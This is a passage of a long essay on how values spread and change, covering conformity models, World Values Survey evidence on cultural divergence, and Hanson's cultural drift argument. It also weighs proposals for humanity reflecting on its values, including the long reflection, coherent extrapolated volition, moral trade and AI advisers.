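The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modeled a different rule, conformity, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People who follow this rule are disproportionately likely to copy whatever most others do.

Suppose each child looks at three adults. If she copied one of them at random, she would become a vegetarian with probability 1/3 when one of the three was vegetarian, and 2/3 when two were. Conformity lowers the first probability to (1 − D)/3 and raises the second to (2 + D)/3, where D is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its strength. With D at 0.5, they become 1/6 and 5/6. Averaging over all the trios a child might meet, a share p becomes

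p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last bracket is negative when p is below half and positive when p is above half. With D at 0.5, a vegetarian minority of 20 per cent falls to 15.2 per cent and keeps shrinking, while a majority of 80 per cent grows to 84.8 per cent and eventually includes everyone.

In Bisin and Verdier's model, when minority parents try harder to pass on their trait, its share q changes by q(1 − q)(1 − 2q). Conformity changes the share by D times that amount in the opposite direction. In the district with 20 per cent vegetarians, parental effort adds 9.6 percentage points to their share and conformity removes 4.8.

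Both can operate at once. Suppose children whose parents fail to pass on their values now copy adults in the conformist way. If minority parents try as hard as before, the vegetarian share still grows, to about 26 per cent. If all parents make only a fifth of that effort, it shrinks to about 17 per cent. So values left to spread by themselves have no tendency to converge or to stay diverse. The outcome depends on how much influence parents have compared with everyone else, which a government affects when it changes the length of compulsory schooling.

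Neither rule depends on whether a value is good. If the whole district ends up eating meat, the reason may only be that most people there ate meat to begin with. The lasting variety in Bisin and Verdier's model comes from parents' determination to pass on their own values, so it isn't evidence of reasonable disagreement. Both models also leave out people who invent new values, think about the ones they have or respond to new circumstances.

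### Four decades of surveys

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has collected views on religion, family, politics and morals from representative samples in many countries. Its founder, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, thought values change as countries develop. People who grow up with enough to eat and little fear of violence tend to take security for granted and care more about expressing themselves. He also thought people form their basic values early in life, so he expected a society's values to change mainly as younger generations replaced older ones.

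Inglehart placed countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from values centred on survival to those centred on self-expression. More recent mapping work also found that more developed societies score higher on both scales (University of the Philippines, *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures have evolved*).

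As Talhelm (2026) points out in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, Inglehart thought economic development pushes societies in a common direction but along "parallel trajectories", so that the distance between them remains. He did not expect the world to end up with one set of values.

Societies' values can grow further apart even when they change in the same direction, if some change faster than others. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, describes Christian Welzel's work on "emancipative values", which favour people's freedom to choose how they live. These values became more common in almost every country he studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Welzel estimated some of the earlier scores because many countries joined the survey late. He also found that wealth and these values each predicted later growth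 in the other, so they may reinforce each other.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They used the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that the survey asked in every wave from 1981 to 2022. For each question, they calculated each country's average answer and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions, mostly those about tolerance and obedience. It rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience.

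Some of their examples show how gaps between places can change:

| Question | One place | Another place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | Australia: 39% to 18% | Pakistan: 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| How justifiable is homosexuality, from 0 to 1? | Canada: 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong: 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Is responsibility an important quality in children? | Canada: 53% to 47% | Hong Kong: 19% to 52% | 34 to 5 points |

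Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canada changed more. On responsibility, they moved in opposite directions and finished much closer together. This last case is an example of convergence, although Talhelm uses it to illustrate divergence.

The overall divergence held when Jackson and Medvedev looked only at countries that had taken part repeatedly, so it does not just reflect new countries joining. The main gap is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, and disagreement within countries has shown no general trend. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier survey waves. Among 33 countries surveyed in each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but not clearly further apart in the 2010s.

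These averages count each country equally, regardless of population, so the results describe national cultures better than humanity as a whole. Preference falsification could account for part of the gap. Someone in Pakistan who privately accepts homosexuality has more reason to hide that view from an interviewer than someone in Canada. As Canadians became freer to admit it, the recorded gap would have grown even if private views had changed equally in both countries. But preference falsification can't easily explain why so many more Pakistanis came to value obedience.

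Talhelm suggests that modernisation can strengthen the values people already hold, because it gives them money and choices to pursue those values. He looked for this effect in China, where rice farming once required villagers to share irrigation and labour, while wheat farming required less cooperation. In 1982, provinces with more rice farming scored only slightly higher on a measure of collectivism (a correlation of 0.18). By 2020, the correlation was 0.38, even though rice provinces had grown somewhat richer than wheat provinces.

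This is weak evidence about values. The measure is based on things like divorce, living alone and three-generation households, and a couple may live with their parents because flats are expensive. With only about thirty provinces, some of the change in the correlation may also be chance.

Education seems to have the opposite effect. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed survey answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. According to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), people with more education were significantly closer to Americans in their values in 70 per cent of the countries, but no such pattern appeared when the comparison was with China, Russia or India. Income and social status did not show the same link with Western values. Muthukrishna thinks school systems still reflect their Western origins.

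The two findings are compatible. A Russian graduate can have values closer to Americans' than her neighbours do, even while the average values of Russia and the United States move apart. White and Muthukrishna compared people with different amounts of education, and some of those who stayed in education longer may already have had more Western values. But if schooling does make people's values more Western, the educated people who run governments, universities and companies may be more alike across countries than the national averages are.

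### Why Hanson thinks culture is drifting

Hanson worries about norms and values that one person can hardly change alone. Lena can try a new recipe this evening, and her neighbours can copy it if they like it, but she can't by herself change the age at which her village expects people to marry. Hanson thinks people are improving easily varied things, such as technology and business methods, faster than ever. Shared norms are harder to improve because whole communities have to try different ones, and some communities have to do better than others.

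Suppose a new marriage norm has a 5 per cent chance of helping a community survive and grow, and otherwise harms it. If a hundred separate villages each adopt a different norm, about five will benefit. The others can copy those five or will gradually lose people to them. If all hundred villages share one culture and adopt the same norm, there is a 95 per cent chance that it harms them all and leaves no successful neighbour to learn from.

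*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, quotes his account of what has changed:

- Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites.
- Wealth, health and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die out. Differences in birth rates still favour some over others, but this takes centuries.
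- Circumstances change much faster, since the world economy now doubles in less than twenty years.
- People admire activists who change norms for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with whether the new norms are adaptive.

Hanson concludes that shared norms are drifting away from what would keep societies going. He uses "drift" for any change that selection doesn't correct, so even a deliberate and popular change can count.

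The first of these claims seems to conflict with Jackson and Medvedev's results. Hanson can answer that even if 76 national cultures are growing apart, they offer far less variety than hundreds of thousands of villages once did. White and Muthukrishna's findings partly support his idea of an elite culture, though White says highly educated people around the world still differ greatly. Nobody surveyed the peasants who lived in those villages, so we can't measure how much variety the world has lost. Talhelm also mentions the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought poverty had kept past civilisations profoundly similar.

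Hanson's main example is the fall in birth rates. He thinks the dominant culture's norms lead people to have too few children to replace themselves, so the population will shrink and innovation will nearly stop in 50 to 100 years. Insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, would then gradually replace everyone else. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would have about 410 million members after two centuries and 13 billion after three.

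### Remedies for drift

According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, encouraging more kinds of community, an obvious remedy, would probably do little unless the communities were insular, because otherwise their children would join the majority. Insular communities might preserve variety, but most people would call them cults and want to suppress them. Elsa's experience shows why, since a community that can shield its children from outside influence can also keep them from finding out that it is harming them.

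Governments could instead try to steer their national cultures towards more adaptive norms. The essay points out that most attempts to engineer culture have failed, some horribly, and that Social Darwinism made people rightly suspicious of the idea. Hanson would also let profit-seeking organisations handle more of what custom now governs, such as education and child-rearing. Competing firms would try different methods, and the unsuccessful ones would close. But a firm survives by satisfying its customers, who may want something other than what keeps a society going for centuries.

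Hanson thinks the law should counter this short-sightedness by allowing foundations that do little except reinvest their money. They would grow faster than the economy until they owned so much capital that returns fell to the economy's growth rate. Investors would then have reason to care about the distant future. He blames a British court ruling of the late 1800s for preventing this, and says the judges feared "the dead hand of the past". Their fear was reasonable, because a foundation that grows for centuries while pursuing its founder's aims might reduce drift by bringing the world closer to value lock-in.

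Hanson himself favors a drastic change in how people govern themselves. He has long advocated futarchy, in which citizens vote on goals and betting markets determine which policies are most likely to achieve them. This could help citizens choose better policies, but their goals would still reflect values that may have drifted. If they voted for comfort, the markets would identify the policies most likely to make them comfortable. Futarchy would counteract drift only if they voted for the long-term survival of their culture, and Hanson complains that few people care enough about that.

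### Are people their values?

Hanson therefore also wants people to be less attached to their values. In *Can We Change Values?*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with Callard, he says people's minds are full of things that got there hastily and without careful thought, so they should wonder how reliable those things are. He has argued elsewhere that people are not their values, since each person existed before acquiring their current values.

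This argument shows that a person can survive a change in her values, but it doesn't show that she should welcome one. Lena existed before she had any compassion for animals, but that is no reason for her to give it up. She would need another value to judge it by, as readers of Hanson's blog have objected. Sandel thinks some attachments are part of who a person is. Even people who disagree with him may feel that they would lose too much of themselves if they changed completely.

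Hanson's own case fits better with Kymlicka's view that a person can question any of her values, but not all of them at once. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that he will stay loyal to his loved ones but can't stay loyal to his culture, so he judged one attachment while keeping another. His advice is sensible if understood this way, because learning that a value came from a careless process is a reason to examine it, as it would be with a belief. People may still decide to keep the value after examining it carefully.

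### Is an adaptive culture a better one?

A culture is adaptive if it tends to survive and spread, and bad cultures can do both. Serfdom lasted for centuries, and a country that took girls out of school and married them off at fifteen might grow faster than its neighbours. So a norm being maladaptive doesn't by itself give anyone a moral reason to abandon it.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace today's liberal societies, selection among cultures will have worked as it should. Hanson says he takes an outside view of culture, but the losses he fears, such as less innovation and less liberalism, are bad by the standards of the threatened culture. The response suggests he could simply say that illiberal groups have more children, which threatens things liberals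 care about.

A reply that appears to be Hanson's accepts much of this. People who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent the empire's fall, and people who like something about their own culture have similar reason to notice what threatens it. On this reading, adaptiveness is valuable as a means, because a culture that loves truth can do little for truth after the culture has disappeared. But there may be easier ways to preserve what people care about. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* mentions monasteries, which have traditionally kept learning alive through bad times.

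Using selection to protect particular values also involves a tension. If people want to keep women's freedom to have careers, and that freedom lowers birth rates, they are asking to exempt it from the selection pressure that Hanson wants to restore. They could look for ways to make careers and large families easier to combine. That would keep the freedom and reduce its effect on birth rates, but it would be deliberate reform rather than selection.

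### How much depends on birth rates?

Hanson suggests that mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness may also be signs of drift, but he is less sure of these and relies mainly on birth rates. Talhelm notes that birth rates fall with modernisation almost everywhere, though some evidence suggests they rise again at very high levels of development. They have fallen in countries whose values were diverging from each other, which suggests that shared circumstances, such as contraception, longer education and the cost of housing, matter as well as shared norms. A couple may also have fewer children than they wanted because they started late, which would be little evidence of how much they value children.

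*Understanding and predicting cultural change* (2026) describes changes in fertility, gender equality and individualism as adaptive responses to new conditions. When nearly all children survive and each needs many years of schooling, having two can be sensible. "Adaptive" here means suited to people's circumstances, whereas Hanson is interested in how many descendants a culture leaves, so the paper contradicts him less directly than it seems to. Two children per couple may suit everyone involved and still be too few to stop the population from shrinking.

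Forecasts over several centuries require trends to continue for that long. A group that would otherwise double every twenty years would not grow at all if half its members left in that time. Members who stayed in a fast-growing group might also become more liberal as it got bigger. Bisin and Verdier found that two groups with different values both persist even when their birth rates differ, provided that a shrinking group puts more effort into passing on its values. So a liberal minority in a mostly Amish world might try much harder to raise liberal children than liberals do today.

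The prediction about innovation is even weaker. It relies on economic models by Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson builds on, doubt that a smaller population would slow innovation so much, because universities and laboratories now produce knowledge far more efficiently than villages did. Hanson replies that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap AI with human abilities could keep innovation going, but doubts it will arrive in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds this too pessimistic given recent progress in AI. Even if AI kept the economy growing, it might not correct the drift in norms.

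### Drift or reform?

Hanson treats activists mainly as a source of drift, but they often succeed because they have good reasons, as the campaigners against slavery did. If a norm changed because people learned more about the harm it did, something other than selection corrected it. Anderson's and Kitcher's accounts of moral progress depend on such corrections.

Societies may have other ways of adjusting. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, propose that migration and economic change have repeatedly left people with inherited traits that no longer suited their conditions. In their theory, this mismatch starts further change, as parents adapt what they pass on, groups borrow from one another, and selection favours some traits. Their evidence includes folklore, music and present-day attitudes. It covers a very long period and can't show whether societies now adjust quickly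 enough, but it suggests that such mismatches are normal and need not be fatal.

Hanson distrusts reasoning about norms on this scale, because acting on a good-sounding argument can have consequences nobody foresaw. This problem is worse for some norms than for others. Slavery had victims who could describe what it did to them, so people could learn that it was wrong without waiting to see which societies survived. The effects of marrying ten years later are spread over several generations, and nobody can complain of them at the time. For norms like that, reformers would learn more if some communities kept the old custom while others tried the new one.

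## Should humanity reflect on its values together or apart?

Communities can keep trying different customs for centuries without anyone deciding which values should guide the distant future. Some writers want humanity to decide this deliberately, before it settles other planets or hands control to machines. They agree that people need more time and better information, but disagree about who should do the thinking and who should make the final decision.

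### Ten billion people debating

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first make themselves safe from catastrophe, then reflect on what is valuable, and only then try to achieve it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which William MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years on this reflection. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

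MacAskill wants people to commit in advance only to things that almost any moral view would welcome, such as more knowledge, more empathy and more time. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new experiences, but people would judge what is right. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it. The debate might end in agreement, or people might conclude that they can't resolve some disagreements and devote different parts of civilisation to different values.

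The idea of a long reflection leaves open how many people would take part. Ord compares it with the Renaissance, but most people alive then had no part in the work we remember the Renaissance for. If a few thousand philosophers did the thinking, everyone else's part in the project would mainly be to wait for the result. The values of people who seldom reflect might also count for less.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, cautions that the prospect of a long reflection makes it safe to leave moral questions to later generations only if those generations are careful and willing to change course. He worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge.

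### What people would want if they had grown up together

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI system should predict the outcome of humanity's reflection and act on it. His first example is a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving the man box A would follow his instructions but not help him. Yudkowsky asks what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

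The last condition makes the imagined reflection social. People develop by dealing with one another, so a prediction of what Lena would become "alone in a padded cell" would leave out much of what shapes her. Yudkowsky also wants the prediction to include the social forces that make people kinder, though it could leave out influences people would rather not have, such as trashy talk shows.

The AI would act only where people's predicted wishes cohere, which is not decided by majority vote. A mild, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also requires more agreement for steering humanity towards something than for preventing something. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but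 not making them eat more. The AI should keep the options open if the outcome depended on a decision humanity had yet to make.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains why people with different values might accept it. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. Similarly, Lena and her aunt could each expect the prediction to support her own view of pork, so both could agree to it beforehand. Where people's wishes did not cohere, as with pizza toppings, the AI would not interfere.

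But the scientist who loses can repeat the experiment, whereas Lena's aunt could hardly check a prediction of what she would want after vastly more thought. Yudkowsky says that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept once it was explained. He allows an AI to go further because he thinks it could predict people better and would lack the human urge to meddle. Arbital calls the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

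### Reflecting first and trading afterwards

MacAskill mentioned a third possibility in another interview. Humanity could divide the universe into ten billion shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let people trade. Each person would then reflect alone or with whomever they chose.

| Design | Who reflects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Living people, perhaps over many generations | Humanity, by a method nobody has settled |
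| Coherent extrapolated volition | Simulated people, in an AI system's prediction | The AI system, where the predicted wishes cohere |
| Separate reflection and trade | Each person or group | Each owner, within the limits of the bargains they make |

Whether people reflect together or apart would matter less if everyone who reflected well ended up with the same values. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that they would. It examines whether most people with power would both reach the correct moral view and want to act on it. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one, so even a small remaining disagreement could deprive each side of most of what it hoped for. Someone who thinks many different futures would be about equally good has less reason to worry about such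 disagreement.

### How deep does present agreement go?

Almost everyone already values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence that people would agree after much more reflection.

One reason is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences will both want to cure diseases. Once everyone is healthy, the first may want people to live in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a terrible loss.

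Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after the US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their values may yet move much further apart. Two walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. If the two walkers take one-metre steps in random directions, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is about 14 metres after 100 steps each and about 141 metres after 10,000.

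Even a slight pull towards the same place would stop the typical distance between the women from growing indefinitely. If each step also took both women 1 per cent of the way back to where they started, the distance would level off at about 10 metres. The random walk therefore shows only what happens if nothing draws people together, and whether anything does is the point in dispute.

Past moral progress might be evidence of such a pull. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people judge history by values that came from that history, so the trend was bound to look like improvement. The trend might have been different if Germany had won the Second World War. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated people protested, and animals such as chickens can't protest. They accept that values around the world seem to be converging on liberal ones, but Jackson and Medvedev's analysis of the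 World Values Survey casts doubt on even that.

### What reflection leaves open

If moral realism is true, arguments might lead people towards the moral truth. But that truth could seem alien to most of them, since it may not resemble what they already want. Philosophers disagree about whether believing a moral claim necessarily motivates people. If it does, people may avoid learning what they ought to do, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth without changing how they act.

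If there are no moral facts, people have even less reason to expect agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "free parameters" for questions that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind to create. Others must decide how much pleasure knowledge is worth, or whether doubling a good thing doubles its value. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how far to trust intuitions when they conflict with a simple theory.

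Two people who are likely to agree on each of several questions may still be unlikely to agree on all of them. Suppose they have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of ten questions, and agreement on one doesn't affect their chance of agreeing on the others. They have only an 11 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

Carlsmith raised a similar doubt about a single person's idealised values in a 2021 essay. Suppose Lena learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic, would turn her into an egoist. Idealised Lena is an egoist if she has read everything, but not if she has avoided books that would corrupt her. But to call the novel corrupting, Lena must already have decided which values are better, which is what idealising her values was supposed to determine.

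More knowledge may not help a person decide what to value. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies and can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. This being may have discovered something wonderful, or may have become a stranger whose wishes no longer matter to him. Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves have only as much authority as she gives them, so at some point she has to choose what to care about.

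This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, because humanity has many more possible idealised versions than Lena does. He asks the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want, but those wishes about extrapolation may also have several idealised versions. His rule that preventing something needs less agreement than steering towards it is a better safeguard, because different versions of Lena may all be horrified by torture even if they agree on little else.

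### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in partial agreement followed by trade. Suppose only a small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, reaches the correct view and wants to act on it. They might still get much of what they want by offering other people things those people value more. A millionaire who loves Roman coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them without owning most of the world's wealth, because the sellers prefer his money.

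People can trade for moral reasons too. If one neighbour cares about litter and another about recycling, the first can agree to recycle if the second agrees not to litter. On a larger scale, most people might be content with a good society in the Milky Way and leave other galaxies to utilitarians.

People with different values can also gain by sharing resources. Suppose one group values only bliss and another only wisdom, and each controls half the world. If each uses only its own half, it gets 50 per cent of what it could achieve with the whole world. If they instead pool their resources to create lives that are both blissful and wise, each might get 90 per cent.

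Trade works less well when each group wants to use everything it can get in its own precise way. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer a group that cares about forests. Vast wealth might make this problem more common, because once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend more on things they can never have enough of, such as monuments to themselves.

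They may not become much more generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, but give away only about $50 billion.

Trade also works only if people keep their agreements and power is widely spread. If a few people control everything, perhaps none of them will hold the correct view. A majority could also ban things that a minority values highly. MacAskill used to estimate that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. By these rough estimates, trade makes a large difference but does not make a very good future likely.

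### Threats

Bargaining gives people a reason to make threats as well as offers. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment thousands of them unless Lena gave him her land. Whether she gave in or refused, she would probably think the world worse than if he had never existed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of the good that trade achieved. This is most likely if suffering counts for more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied the problem closely. Researchers publish little about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

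The rules of bargaining can reward malice even if nobody makes a threat, as Arbital explains in a note added in 2023. Suppose people know that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. One person in a hundred sincerely wants everyone else to suffer, and would do 100 times as much harm as dictator as any of the others would do good. For the others, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than a future containing nothing good or bad. They would therefore rather give the hostile 1 per cent all the resources, on condition that this group did no harm, than face the lottery.

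The note credits Thomas Cederborg with the objection, and Yudkowsky accepts that it rules out starting from such a lottery. So people who reflect separately still need to agree on what happens if the bargaining fails.

### Advisers that argue back

AI could help people reflect on their values individually. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) considers AI advisers that would help each person live by her own values. An adviser would build one model of the person as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and try to narrow the gap between the two.

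Suppose Lena has started eating meat again and asks her adviser whether to accept the roast at her aunt's house. The adviser reminds her that she wanted to give up meat, and she replies that she no longer cares about that. The adviser may have misunderstood her originally, her values may have changed, or she may be making excuses because the roast smells good. If the adviser insists on her old values, it may hold her to ones she has outgrown, but if it accepts whatever she says, it may help her deceive herself. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

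His solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser could ask Lena what changed her mind and point out where her actions don't match her words. She could ask it for reasons too. The adviser would expect a better explanation for a sudden, large change than for a small one, but it would not overrule her.

This is a promising way to help someone without taking over her values, but Lang's design is untested. Even friends who have known each other for years often can't tell an excuse from a change of heart. Asking for reasons also favours old values, because someone who has just begun to love jazz may find it hard to say why.

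Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that most people would want advice that might overturn their values. Politicians, for example, tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to advance it. A man may buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after endless reflection, he would spend the money on strangers instead.

### The case for reflecting apart

If a billion people consulted the same AI adviser, they might agree only because they had all heard the same arguments. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed why.

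Suppose eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and none influences the others. The majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 people, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if ten of the eleven copy the eleventh, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, although the vote is unanimous.

Even limited copying makes the majority much less accurate. If four people copy a fifth and the remaining six judge for themselves, the majority is right about 62 per cent of the time. But independence does not help people who tend to be wrong. If each of the eleven had only a 0.4 chance of being right and judged independently, the majority would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

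People can also share evidence without copying one another's conclusions. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. Each uses the method she currently thinks is better, observes the results, shares them with the scientists she is connected to and updates her beliefs.

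If every scientist hears from all the others, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to abandon the new method, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two others, the discouraging results spread more slowly and someone is more likely to keep testing the method. Zollman found that sparser networks could be more reliable, although they took longer to reach a conclusion.

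*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tested a wider range of cases. It found that sparse networks had a clear advantage only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little evidence in each round and very similar methods. When learning was easier, well-connected groups were faster and about as reliable.

Questions about how to live may be hard in this way, because lives are long and their outcomes are difficult to compare. But Condorcet's and Zollman's results apply only to questions that have a correct answer. A moral realist can apply them to values themselves, if people's moral judgements tend to be right. An anti-realist can apply them to factual questions, such as what pigs feel, but not to whether compassion matters more than tradition.

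Anti-realists have a different reason to favour reflecting apart. If people would reach different values on their own, a joint process that produces agreement must move some of them away from those values. Separate reflection might also help show whether realism is true. MacAskill said that if well-informed people reflected for a very long time and still didn't converge, he would be more doubtful that there is a fact to discover.

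### The case for reflecting together

Other people can expose mistakes that a person would miss alone. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle. People see four cards, showing for example E, K, 4 and 7, and have to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. Only 9 per cent of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

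People can recognise the answer to a logic puzzle once someone explains it, but often not the answer to a moral question. Others can still point out inconsistencies and false beliefs in their moral reasoning. British slaveholders who talked only among themselves could go on describing enslaved people as contented. Someone who reflects with an adviser modelled on her own opinions may be similarly sheltered from correction, even if the adviser argues with her.

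People who share a world also need shared terms, even if they disagree about what is valuable. They have to decide who takes part in the bargaining, what counts as a threat and who enforces agreements. They must also decide when to bargain, because the same procedure can produce different results at different times. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people today would be satisfied with a comfortable life, which would take very little of the universe's resources. But once they were immensely rich, they might want as much of the rest as they could get.

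### Status, delay and central control

People who reflect together care what others think of them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in *Morality Is Scary* (2021) that people's moral views may depend largely on competition for status. If so, people can gain status by appearing more committed than their neighbours, whether or not they are right, and a group can drive itself to extremes. Ten thousand years of debate might then produce an elaborate defence of whichever views had earned the most admiration.

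Concern for status also encourages preference falsification. If doubters keep quiet, the most needed objections go unheard, and a secret ballot at the end can't supply arguments that nobody dared to make. Deliberative polls reduce this pressure with mixed groups and confidential questionnaires, but only for a weekend. Small groups that reflect separately also have status contests, but each group's mistakes are less likely to spread to everyone.

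Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects to the delay that a long reflection would require. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks it would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to consider it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

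Readers of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post about his essay, suggested that a long reflection could allow changes that were hard to reverse, as long as reversing them remained possible in principle. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if people are willing to do whatever it takes to undo it. A long reflection that forbids only irreversible changes would therefore allow much of what its supporters fear, while one that also forbids changes that are very hard to undo would require somebody to supervise most of what people do.

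In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could make itself safe enough to begin such a reflection. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power that controlled all nuclear weapons. People might also have to enhance their own intelligence. The reflection was supposed to examine decisions like these before humanity made them.

Stocker also doubts that people could keep a long reflection going. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and many people in each would have to give up benefits for people they would never meet. The first group to leave and claim resources in space might gain enormously, and if everyone expects someone else to leave, each group has more reason to go first. Like a regime trying to lock in its values, a long reflection would probably not last that long unless its risk of collapse became very small.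 Its organisers could reduce the risk by controlling people more tightly, but that would bring the reflection closer to the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

A sufficiently powerful computer might finish the reflection in days, leaving little time for anyone to break away. Stocker answers that people could still make disastrous choices while building the computer. He also doubts that there is one right answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks that good values can conflict in ways no society can fully reconcile. Athens, for example, gave its citizens more freedom, while Sparta demanded military service and discipline. Philosophers in a long reflection might also defend whatever made their own work possible, just as Aristotle defended the slavery his society relied on.

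*How to make the future better*, a companion to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, suggests a narrower delay. Countries could postpone large-scale space settlement and resource extraction, since these might let one country or company turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance. Life on Earth could keep changing in the meantime. Enforcing the delay would mean monitoring those able to launch spacecraft, which is much easier than supervising everyone. But those able to launch would still be tempted to go first, and the delay would not stop anyone from locking in their values on Earth.
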